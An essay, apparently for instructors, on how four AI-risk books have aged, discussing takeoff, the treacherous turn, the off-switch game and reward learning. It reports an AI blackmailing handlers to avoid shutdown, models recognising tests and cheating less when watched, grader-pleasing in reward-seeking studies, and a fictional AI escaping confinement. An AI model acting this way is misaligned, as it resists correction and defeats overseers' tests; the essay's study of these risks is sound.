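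The objection that trade books contain no problems is the easiest to answer, because other people can write the problems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the trade book *AI Snake Oil*, have published exercises for instructors who teach with it. In one, students fact-check Moravec's paradox, the popular claim that what is hard for people is easy for computers and vice versa. Students need no mathematics for this, only a willingness to ask what would count as evidence. The boat-race calculation requires little more than summing a geometric series, which many students learned at school. An instructor could assign a chapter of *Human Compatible* with the boat-race calculation as that week's homework.

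## How Superintelligence and Life 3.0 have aged

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out eight years before ChatGPT and Tegmark's *Life 3.0* five years before it, so neither could discuss the systems that students now use every day. The John Templeton Foundation, which funds research in science and philosophy, says that *Superintelligence* "has both aged and endured", which is about right for both books. Their chapters on the technology of the time have aged, but the chapters on what any very capable machine might do, however it is built, have mostly endured.

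### Bostrom's routes to superintelligence

Bostrom's second chapter describes five routes to superintelligence. Programmers could build an AI. Scientists could scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working copy on a computer, which he calls whole brain emulation. Parents could select embryos for intelligence over several generations, or surgeons could connect brains to computers. Finally, people could organise themselves and their networks so well that the whole group counted as superintelligent.

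Bostrom thought AI might plausibly be the first route to superintelligence, but he took whole brain emulation very seriously. In chapter 14 he considers whether people should promote it. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group, says the answer depends partly on how pessimistic people are about controlling AI. Deep learning has since overtaken emulation. A student who reads chapter 2 today will spend a lot of time on routes that nobody took, and Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, also thinks the material on genetic enhancement is too long.

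Bostrom's forecasts had mixed success. He noted that Go programs were gaining about one rank a year and guessed that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Eden counts this among the predictions that were "spot on", but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol only 20 months after the book came out, so Bostrom was much too cautious. He did better in expecting demand from AI to drive up the price of computing, which Eden thinks has happened.

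Bostrom's most interesting forecast was that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would probably either have an AI that could do everything else people can do, or be very close to having one. In April 2026 Eden thought this slightly wrong, because language models had led neither to general intelligence nor to faster science. The point about science is already out of date. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its model Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. For one of the physics problems, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the model completed, largely on its own, a calculation from 2003 that had been too laborious to finish.

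But the abilities have arrived very unevenly. Bostrom's sixth chapter lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Hacking is well advanced. Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable but with looser safeguards, rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in a test that Pogorelec describes. Yet in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version judged that version "well below" the company's own researchers and engineers. "Human-level AI", a milestone Bostrom uses throughout the book, is hard to date when a system is far above people at one task and below them at another.

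### How fast a takeoff might be

Chapter 4 asks how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls the transition slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likelier than a slow one. His reasoning uses the formula that DeChant's students at Columbia read beside Felten's criticism:

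rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, splits the optimization power (the effort and skill applied) into two parts. The system itself contributes α times its intelligence, *I*, and outside researchers contribute a fixed amount, β. If recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve) is a constant, *k*, then

dI/dt = (αI + β)/k

and the solution, starting from intelligence I₀, is

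I(t) = (I₀ + β/α)e^(αt/k) − β/α

This is exponential growth. In an invented example, researchers supply 1 unit of effort, each unit of the system's intelligence adds another 0.1, recalcitrance is 1, and the system starts at intelligence 1. It reaches 10 after about six years and 100 about 17 years later. Without the system's contribution, it would take nine years to reach 10 and another 90 to reach 100.

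At intelligence 10, the system in this example contributes as much as the researchers do. Bostrom calls this point crossover, because afterwards the system drives most of its own improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, another set of notes from the reading group, uses Google to show why a useful product can be far from crossover. If Google's staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, making the search engine 10 per cent faster would save them only 0.05 per cent of their working time, and the next improvement would hardly come any sooner.

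The argument depends on recalcitrance, and Benthall objects that Bostrom never mentions that it might rise with intelligence. This isn't quite fair, since chapter 4 predicts diminishing returns from better diets, drugs and organisations, and eventually from emulations. For AI, though, Bostrom mostly gives reasons why recalcitrance could be low. Benthall's stronger argument is about prediction, which he thinks any intelligent system must be good at. He argues that a system can improve its calculations only until they are perfect, and can run only as fast as its hardware allows. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions, and it has to collect better data from the outside world. He concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very much by rewriting its own code.

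The existence of a limit does not establish how far away it is, however, and companies have been buying hardware and collecting data for their models since 2017. Benthall's argument is strongest against a program that improves itself without outside help, and much weaker against a company whose AI helps its engineers.

In the same chapter, Bostrom suggested that a human-level AI might quickly become much smarter by reading the whole internet. Soon after the book came out, someone in the reading group asked why it wouldn't have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. Developers did train language models on enormous amounts of online text while the models were still well below human level, so one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a sudden jump no longer holds.

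AI now does part of AI research, which makes the rest of the chapter more relevant than it was in 2014. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

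A rough calculation puts this in Bostrom's terms. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and contributions simply add up, AI assistance supplies 0.8 of the 2, or 40 per cent of current progress, which is close to the crossover point of 50 per cent. But METR's estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, which puts AI's share between 7 and 52 per cent. The calculation also leaves out any help that AI was already giving before the speed-up.

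Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either, which suggests that recalcitrance hasn't risen much so far. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that Bostrom expected after crossover.) METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly. The speed-up has still taken many months. On these figures, Bostrom's moderate takeoff looks possible, while a takeoff in minutes or days looks like an idea from when people imagined a single program waking up.

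### Goals and intelligence

Bostrom's seventh chapter contains the two claims that depend least on what AI was like in 2014. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could be brilliant at physics and politics and have making paperclips as its only goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction and planning, and that skill can serve any goal. It need not lead a machine to see that making paperclips is a silly goal, though people tend to assume it would.

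Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so a well-behaved chatbot can't refute it. His argument also depends on a separate claim, that a superintelligence is unlikely to share human values unless someone works hard to instil them. Language models are relevant to this second claim, because a system trained on human writing may be more likely to end up with recognisably human goals than one that starts from nothing. Teachers should distinguish the two claims, because students often think that evidence against the second refutes the first.

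The chapter's other main claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain subgoals will usually help an AI whatever its final goal is. Bostrom lists five: staying in operation, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. For example, an AI built to make paperclips will make fewer of them if it lets people switch it off or change its goal to making staples.

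This applies to systems that pursue a goal over time. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has little use for resources, so a student in early 2023 could reasonably have thought the chapter irrelevant to language models. Agents that work towards a goal for hours fit Bostrom's description much better. In *AI Book Club discussion recording of 'Life 3.0'* (Johnson, 2026), a book club member recalled a test in which an AI with access to a company's email blackmailed its handlers to avoid a shutdown. He thought it did this because it couldn't finish its job if they switched it off, not because it had become conscious or malicious. Testers invent scenarios like this to provoke bad behaviour, so the results can't show how often it would happen in ordinary use, but Bostrom's chapter explains the reasoning very well.

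### The treacherous turn

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes what he calls the treacherous turn. An AI with bad goals might behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and act on its real goals only when nobody could stop it. Testing might therefore fail to reveal that an AI is unsafe.

Suppose testers think an AI is as likely to have bad goals as good ones. A good AI always passes their test, and a bad one passes half the time. After a pass, the chance that the AI is bad falls from 50 per cent to 33. But if a bad AI can usually recognise a test, and so passes 95 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 49. A hundred more tests of the same kind won't help much if the AI recognises all of them.

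In 2014 this was a thought experiment. Current models often suspect that they are being tested, and the suspicion can affect what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

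*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when peralice added a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had hardly any effect on the previous version, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

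These results support one part of Bostrom's idea, that a capable system can behave better when it detects that someone is watching. They don't show a system hiding a long-term goal until it is strong enough to act on it, and a model that cheats in a third of runs in an obvious trap conceals its behavior poorly. An instructor could assign the pages on the treacherous turn with peralice's chart and ask students which steps of the argument now have evidence.

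### Whether language models weaken the worry about values

Bostrom also worried about how anyone would specify human values for a machine. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. He calls this perverse instantiation, when an AI fulfils an instruction in a way that the people who wrote it would hate. A programmer can't easily prevent it, because "happiness" isn't a term in any programming language and philosophers have never agreed on a definition.

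People who think language models have weakened this worry can point out that the models learned the concept from text, along with thousands of others, without anyone having to define it. A model asked whether paralysed faces would satisfy the request will answer no and explain why. On Bostrom's picture, an AI might be too simple to grasp human values while people could still correct it, and too powerful to correct by the time it understood them. Language models learned these concepts while they were still weak, so developers have had years to use those concepts in training. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* (2024) credits Bostrom with making AI safety a serious subject but objects that a great deal has to go "consistently and infallibly wrong" for catastrophe to follow. That objection is stronger now that developers have had years of practice on weaker systems.

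Bostrom's defenders reply that he never said a superintelligence would misunderstand people. In chapter 8 he grants that the AI may know its makers meant something else, but argues that it would still pursue the goal they actually gave it. On this view, language models have solved the problem of understanding what people mean, which a superintelligence would have solved anyway, but not the harder problem of giving an AI the goal of doing what they mean.

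Both replies are partly right, because the book describes two problems. Getting a description of human values into a machine has become far easier, but the evidence is mixed on getting the machine to act on it. Fable 5.2 seems to have learned what its testers wanted, since it cheated much less when the prompt mentioned measurement, yet it still cheated when that line was missing. But across peralice's whole benchmark it cheated about 10 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Training may be improving its motives, or only its ability to recognise a test, and we can't tell which from this experiment. The book's pages on motivation are still worth assigning, but those on the difficulty of defining happiness in code mostly aren't.

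### What Bostrom thinks now

Students who read only *Superintelligence* will get an outdated idea of Bostrom's thinking. The book ends by calling the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority", at least from an impersonal point of view, which counts everyone who might ever live. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he turned to what people would do with their lives if everything went well. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asked when to build superintelligence if only people alive now count.

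He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient who will soon die without risky surgery. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy as long as

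(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or *x* is below about 97 per cent. The result relies heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be one in three. It also relies on averages. At a risk of 90 per cent, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 140, although nine times out of ten everybody dies immediately. 

Later versions of the model add discounting, quality of life and the option of waiting while safety research progresses. The best delay is usually a few years at most. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and waiting gains little if it improves very slowly. For many settings, Bostrom recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use.

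Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper is less of a reversal than it looks, because Bostrom had already written in Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* that speed is in the interests of living people, many of whom will die waiting. He has changed whose interests he is calculating for. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, the writer of a reply that appears to be from Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse this standpoint all things considered, only as one part of a more complex view. An instructor could have students compare the paper's opening pages with the book's last chapters and identify the assumption that separates them.

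### Tegmark's story and his learning machines

Tegmark sorts life by what it can redesign. Life 1.0, such as a bacterium, depends on evolution for both its body and its behaviour. People are Life 2.0, because they can learn new skills and ideas, which he calls their software, but can't change much about the bodies they evolved. Life 3.0 could redesign both its software and its body.

Tegmark opens Life 3.0 with a story about a group of researchers, the Omega team, who secretly build an AI called Prometheus and keep it cut off from the internet. They use it to earn millions on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Then they have it make animated films and build a media empire, which gradually shifts public opinion until the Omegas hold more power than any government. Prometheus never rebels in this version, but later in the book Tegmark shows how it could escape its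 confinement by simulating an employee's dead wife.

*Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'* (Johnson, 2026) compares the Omega story with the AI takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In both, the AI gains power through business that looks harmless. That part of the Omega story has held up, and an AI that earns money from small online tasks is now easy to imagine. The setting is more dated, because Tegmark's team has a huge secret lead, whereas several companies now compete in public and advertise their agents' internet access. Students can usefully ask whether competition would have made the Omegas' plan harder or just made them more careless.

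The second chapter explains how matter can remember, compute and learn. Tegmark's main point is that none of these depends on the material, so the same calculation can run in a brain or on a chip, and nothing about silicon prevents it from being intelligent. His account of how neural networks learn still holds, but it leaves out the training that produces a chatbot. His leading examples elsewhere in the book are game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which learned by trying to win. A student who reads no further may think every AI tries to maximize a score, and will need about half a lecture on language models to correct this.

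### Tegmark's futures, cosmology and consciousness

Chapter 5 of *Life 3.0* describes twelve possible futures. In three, a superintelligence rules as a benevolent dictator, a protector god that intervenes only to prevent disasters, or a zookeeper that keeps a few people for study. In two others, people keep it as an "enslaved god" or build a "gatekeeper" whose only task is to stop anyone from creating a rival. Machines replace humanity in two more, either as conquerors or as descendants that people are proud of. Four futures have no superintelligence: an egalitarian society without property, a surveillance state that bans the research, a return to pre-industrial life, and the self-destruction of humanity before it builds one. The remaining future is a libertarian world in which people and machines live side by side and trade.

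This chapter has hardly aged, because it is about what people should want rather than what engineers can build. It also suits a seminar, because students can rank the futures and argue about the ranking without technical knowledge.

The sixth chapter, on cosmology, hasn't aged much either, but it is difficult to justify in a course on risk. Tegmark works out how much energy a superintelligence could extract from matter using Dyson spheres (shells built around stars), spinning black holes and quasars, and how the speed of light would limit its expansion. The physics supports the claim that an early catastrophe could prevent an enormous future, but readers tend to lose track of this point. Johnson writes that he temporarily lost sight of Tegmark's purpose, and the member of his club who liked science fiction skimmed the chapter and suspected Tegmark of showing off.

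Johnson recommends chapter 7, on goals, above all the others. It starts from thermodynamics. Tegmark argues that living things are a very efficient way of spreading energy, though they seem to be an exception to the tendency of energy to spread out and disorder to grow, and that replication began as a way to do this. People escaped the goal that evolution gave them, for example by inventing birth control, and an AI might outgrow its makers' goals in a similar way. Tegmark compares the hope that it won't to a four-year-old's belief that, once grown up, she will want to build a giant gingerbread house and eat sweets in it all day.

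Tegmark disagrees here with Bostrom, who lists keeping its present goals among the things almost any AI would try to do. Their views are partly compatible, because Bostrom's argument applies to a planner that already has a clear goal, while Tegmark is thinking about one whose understanding of its goal changes as it learns. Language models, whose goals are unclear, may be closer to Tegmark's case. The disagreement would make a good essay question, and students would need to read only one chapter of each book to answer it.

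The eighth chapter of *Life 3.0* asks which physical systems have experiences. Johnson expected to find the subject boring but didn't. It has little to do with whether AI is dangerous, since Tegmark says the danger comes from competent machines with the wrong goals. But unlike readers in 2017, students today may have had long conversations with a machine that talked about its feelings, so a class will want to discuss this chapter first.

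Tegmark ends with the conference at Asilomar in California, where researchers agreed on 23 principles for beneficial AI. Johnson finds the principles somewhat naive now that companies and countries are racing each other. He also thinks a version written today would be more urgent and say more about jobs. Three people were at his club's meeting about the book. None was wildly enthusiastic, and one said the book must have been great in 2017 but now felt overwhelming. They were adults reading for pleasure, so undergraduates may react differently.

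### Chapter guides

*Superintelligence*, using the chapter order of the 2016 paperback:

| Chapter | Verdict | Reason, or what to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Past developments and present capabilities | Historical interest | The "state of the art" is that of 2014 |
| 2. Paths to superintelligence | Historical interest | Four of the five routes have fallen behind |
| 3. Forms of superintelligence | Usable as it stands | Distinguishes faster, more numerous and better minds |
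| 4. The kinetics of an intelligence explosion | Usable with an update | Add METR's estimates for Anthropic |
| 5. Decisive strategic advantage | Usable with an update | Add the present competition among companies |
| 6. Cognitive superpowers | Usable with an update | Add current results, especially in hacking |
| 7. The superintelligent will | Usable as it stands | The best single chapter to assign |
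| 8. Is the default outcome doom? | Usable with an update | Add evidence that models recognise tests |
| 9. The control problem | Usable with an update | Confinement now has to work for agents with internet access |
| 10. Oracles, genies, sovereigns, tools | Usable with an update | Have students classify chatbots and agents |
| 11. Multipolar scenarios | Usable with an update | Replace emulated workers with copies of AI agents |
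| 12. Acquiring values | Usable with an update | Add training on text and human feedback |
| 13. Choosing the criteria for choosing | Usable as it stands | The philosophical question is the same |
| 14. The strategic picture | Usable with an update | Add Bostrom's 2026 paper and skip brain emulation |
| 15. Crunch time | Historical interest | Advice for a field that hardly existed yet |
| Afterword | Historical interest | Covers developments up to 2016 |

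*Life 3.0*:

| Chapter | Verdict | Reason, or what to add |
|---|---|---|
| Prelude: the Omega team | Usable with an update | Add rival companies and AI with internet access |
| 1. The most important conversation | Usable with an update | The three stages of life hold up, but the forecasts are old |
| 2. Matter turns intelligent | Usable with an update | Add how developers train language models |
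| 3. The near future | Historical interest | Most of that future has now happened |
| 4. Intelligence explosion? | Usable with an update | Add METR's estimates for Anthropic |
| 5. The next 10,000 years | Usable as it stands | Good for discussion in any department |
| 6. Our cosmic endowment | Usable as it stands | Sound physics, but a course on risk can skip it |
| 7. Goals | Usable as it stands | Pair with chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* |
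| 8. Consciousness | Usable with an update | Add the question of whether chatbots have experiences |
| Epilogue: the Future of Life Institute | Historical interest | Records what researchers hoped for in 2017 |

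## How Human Compatible and The Alignment Problem have aged

The best chapters of *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* have aged well because they hardly depend on how people build AI. *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem* are closer to the practice of machine learning, so students can learn more from them about how AI works, but they are also more likely to be out of date. Both books came out before ChatGPT and before companies settled on their present ways of training models.

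### Russell's case against fixed objectives

Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers build an optimising machine, give it an objective and let it run. This worked well while machines were stupid and could do little, because engineers who chose a bad objective could switch the machine off, fix it and try again. A far more capable machine would keep pursuing the bad objective and, for the reasons Bostrom gives, would resist any attempt to switch it off. It might even deceive people until it was too late to intervene.

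People can't list everything they care about, so they can't fix a flawed objective just by writing a better one. Prohibitions don't help much either. A robot told to fetch coffee without disabling its off switch could still keep people away from the switch by surrounding it with a moat full of piranhas.

Russell therefore proposes three principles, which he offers to AI researchers as a guide and not as laws to program into a machine:

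1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about what they prefer.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. The machine has to predict these preferences but needn't share them. A robot in a vegetarian household would learn not to cook meat there, but could still cook it for the neighbours.

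A game in chapter 8 of Russell's *Human Compatible* shows how behaviour can carry information. A user's values for one paperclip and one staple add up to $1. She makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot that has seen her choice then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55. On her own, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With the robot watching, she does better to make one of each. That pair is worth only $1.00, but it signals to the robot to make 50 of each, worth $50, instead of 90 staples, worth $49.50.

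### The off-switch example

Russell's best-known result comes from the same way of thinking. A software assistant could book its user into an expensive hotel. It doesn't know how much she would like the hotel at that price, and it treats every value from −40 to +60 as equally likely. Booking at once has an average value of 10, while dropping the idea has a value of 0.

It can also explain the plan and let her decide. There is a 40 per cent chance that she would dislike the hotel, in which case she says no and the value is 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that she would like it, and the average value is then 30. Waiting is therefore worth

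0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18

which beats booking at once by 8. Those 8 points are the bad bookings she prevents, a 40 per cent chance of losing 20 on average. A machine that was certain of her wishes would gain nothing by asking, so it would have no reason to leave her in control.

The calculation assumes that the user approves the booking exactly when it is good for her. Under that assumption, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that, in general, letting the person decide is never worse for the machine's objective, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes from its plan.

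The result is weaker if the user makes mistakes. Suppose, for simplicity, that she gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, whatever is at stake. Waiting is then worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 18 − 26*e*, which is more than the 10 from booking at once as long as she errs less than about 31 per cent of the time. Now suppose the assistant is more confident, with values between −10 and +90. Booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so the assistant will book without waiting for her once her error rate is just over 1 per cent.

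Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and think it is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. A class could discuss the uncomfortable question of whether adults would look much like toddlers to a superintelligence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. When people are imperfectly rational, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

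Uncertainty also has a drawback, because an assistant that is too unsure of its user's wishes isn't much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows as the machine has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose systems. They also point out that in their game the machine can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision. A machine with another source of information might disable the switch, study that source and then decide for itself.

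### When the machine's assumptions are wrong

Programmers' errors are a problem in addition to human error. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gave an example in which the machine's uncertainty doesn't help at all. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, refers to games in which a machine helps a person while learning what she wants. In the example, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person who knows the risky action's value tells the machine what to do.

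In one case out of ten, however, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain which, but both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. If she orders it to shut down before any harm happens, it ignores her for the same reason. The disaster occurs in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the average value by 2.5, while the other 95 per cent can add at most 1.9, so no instructions from the person can make this machine worth running.

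Hard-wiring the machine to obey the shutdown command fixes the problem and gives an average value of 0.9, but the fix fails if the machine can find a route that avoids the button. Carey concludes that proofs about uncertain machines cannot replace a shutdown button that works even when other parts of the program are faulty.

Russell, writing two years later, discusses a milder version of this problem. If a robot is sure that its user values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, and the true figure is 12 cents, it will eventually become certain that the figure is 25 and stop asking. He proposes never ruling out any possible preference in advance, but admits he knows of no working robot that does this. Carey had already argued that reasoning over every possible set of values would take far too much computation. Students who read only chapter 7 of *Human Compatible* will miss this difficulty.

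The third principle, that machines should learn what people want from what they do, has also proved difficult to apply. It requires a model of how wishes lead to actions. A machine that assumes people always act on their wishes will infer that a smoker who keeps failing to quit doesn't want to quit. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) works out mathematically how wrong such a model can be before the machine's inferences become unreliable, and finds that many plausible mistakes are enough to make them so. Language models partly avoid this problem because they also learn from what people write about their wishes, which may include a smoker saying that he wants to quit.

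These objections show that Russell's alternative is a research programme, which the phrase "provably beneficial" can easily obscure. They don't refute his main criticism, because a machine with a fixed and wrong objective is still dangerous.

### Christian's three parts

Christian offers no such programme. He told Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, that he spent four years on the research and did about a hundred interviews. A typical chapter follows a few researchers as they run into a problem, try something and discover what they overlooked. One of them, Rich Caruana, worked on models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned from hospital records that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, but a doctor who relied on the model's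 prediction and sent them home could have killed them.

*The Alignment Problem* has three parts of three chapters each. "Prophecy" is about systems that make predictions, and covers their training data, fairness, and whether people can understand how they reach an answer. "Agency" is about systems that act. Christian tells the history of reinforcement learning alongside the psychology of reward, from animal experiments to dopamine, and explains how designers reward progress and curiosity. "Normativity" is about how machines could learn what people want by imitating them, inferring their goals, or remaining uncertain about those goals. Students read about biased software they may already have encountered before they reach the worries about control that Russell starts with.

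Christian's way of reporting has mostly helped *The Alignment Problem* age well. A reader can't refute an account of what Caruana found in the 1990s by pointing to a model from 2026. But a class looking for one argument to test won't find it in this book. The book also draws heavily on CHAI, which lists 16 of its researchers whose work Christian describes, including the four who wrote *The Off-Switch Game* and Dan Hendrycks, who later wrote the free textbook. Instructors who assign the book as an outsider's check on Russell may therefore find it less independent than they expected.

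### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

The second chapter of *The Alignment Problem*, on fairness, has probably aged least. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit another crime. Among people who didn't reoffend, the software had labelled black defendants high-risk far more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Each side used a reasonable definition of fairness, and mathematicians soon showed that the two definitions usually conflict.

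An invented example with two groups of 1,000 people illustrates the conflict. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. In both groups, the software misses 20 per cent of future offenders, and 80 per cent of the people it flags as high-risk go on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (80 per cent) | 400 | 160 |
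| Everyone flagged, if 80 per cent of flags are right | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who won't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20 per cent | 5 per cent |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as a harmless person in group B, although the software treats the groups alike by the other two measures. In general, if *p* is the share of a group who will reoffend,

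false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If the software has the same precision and miss rate for two groups, its false positive rates for them can be equal only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the software never flags anyone wrongly.

A designer could cut group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent, perhaps by collecting better data on that group. If the miss rate stayed the same, the software would flag 400 people in group A correctly and 25 wrongly. Its flags would then be right 94 per cent of the time in group A and 80 per cent in group B, so a judge would have reason to treat the same label differently depending on the defendant's group.

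This arithmetic doesn't depend on how the software works. It also applies to a language model that sorts job applications, so the chapter needs no technical update. An instructor should still question the inputs. Courts record arrests and convictions, not crimes, so if the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, the figures of 500 and 200 may partly reflect that difference in policing. A class also can't work out from the arithmetic which kind of unfairness is worse.

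### How companies train models now

Christian's eighth chapter describes an early version of the method later used to train ChatGPT. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. They showed a person pairs of short clips of the robot and asked which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the person's answers, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to make movements that the reward model scored highly. The robot learned to flip after about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

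To train a chatbot, companies replace the clips with written answers. Developers commonly assume that if the reward model gives answer A a score *a* and answer B a score *b*, a person will prefer A with probability

1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen over it. The scores therefore measure what people choose, and people sometimes choose badly. If they pick a flattering answer over an accurate one three times out of four, the flattering answer scores about 1.1 points higher, and training then pushes the chatbot towards flattery.

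Students who know only the backflip example will miss the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, because the language technology in Christian's first chapter is mainly word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. They will also miss that much of today's reinforcement learning relies on automatic tests of code or of answers to mathematical problems instead of human judges.

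Current training follows Russell's principles only in part. Human choices supply some of the information about what people want, as his third principle requires. But during training, the reward model's scores work much like the fixed objective he warned about, and a program that tests the chatbot's code is an even clearer example of one. A chatbot may ask what its user meant, but probably because training rewarded such questions. Nobody has programmed it to do a calculation like the one in the hotel example.

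A deeper mismatch is that Russell's proofs start from a machine that has the objective its designers chose, while nobody installs an objective in a language model. Many different objectives might produce the behaviour that training rewards. Russell noticed something similar at the end of chapter 8. He writes that it sounds obvious that AlphaGo wants to win at Go, but once it calculates that its opponent can force a win, it plays more or less at random instead of trying a tricky move. He concludes that talking about a robot with a given purpose helps intuition but can't lead to theorems about real machines.

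In chapter 7 of *Human Compatible*, Russell dismisses any way of building AI that guarantees people won't understand the result, such as brain emulation or simulated evolution. A good seminar question would be whether deep learning belongs on the same list.

### Models that please their grader

Russell foresaw one problem with learning from human feedback. If people reward a machine for good behaviour, he argues, a capable enough machine will find a way to control them so that they give it the maximum reward. His solution is to build machines that treat a reward as information about how well they are doing, so that faking it would only lose them information.

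Recent evidence supports a much milder version of this worry. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches models to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text indicates that the grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

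Such cases are hard to count, because a model that pleases its grader and a model that serves its users usually behave the same way. The researchers therefore made the two goals conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, which included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained the first copy further on invented articles and textbook pages in which the grader rewards one style of code and the user or OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained the second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the first style. If the first copy used it 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour.

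*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains why the opposing preference matters. A model that learns only which style the grader likes might adopt that style because it infers that the user likes it too.

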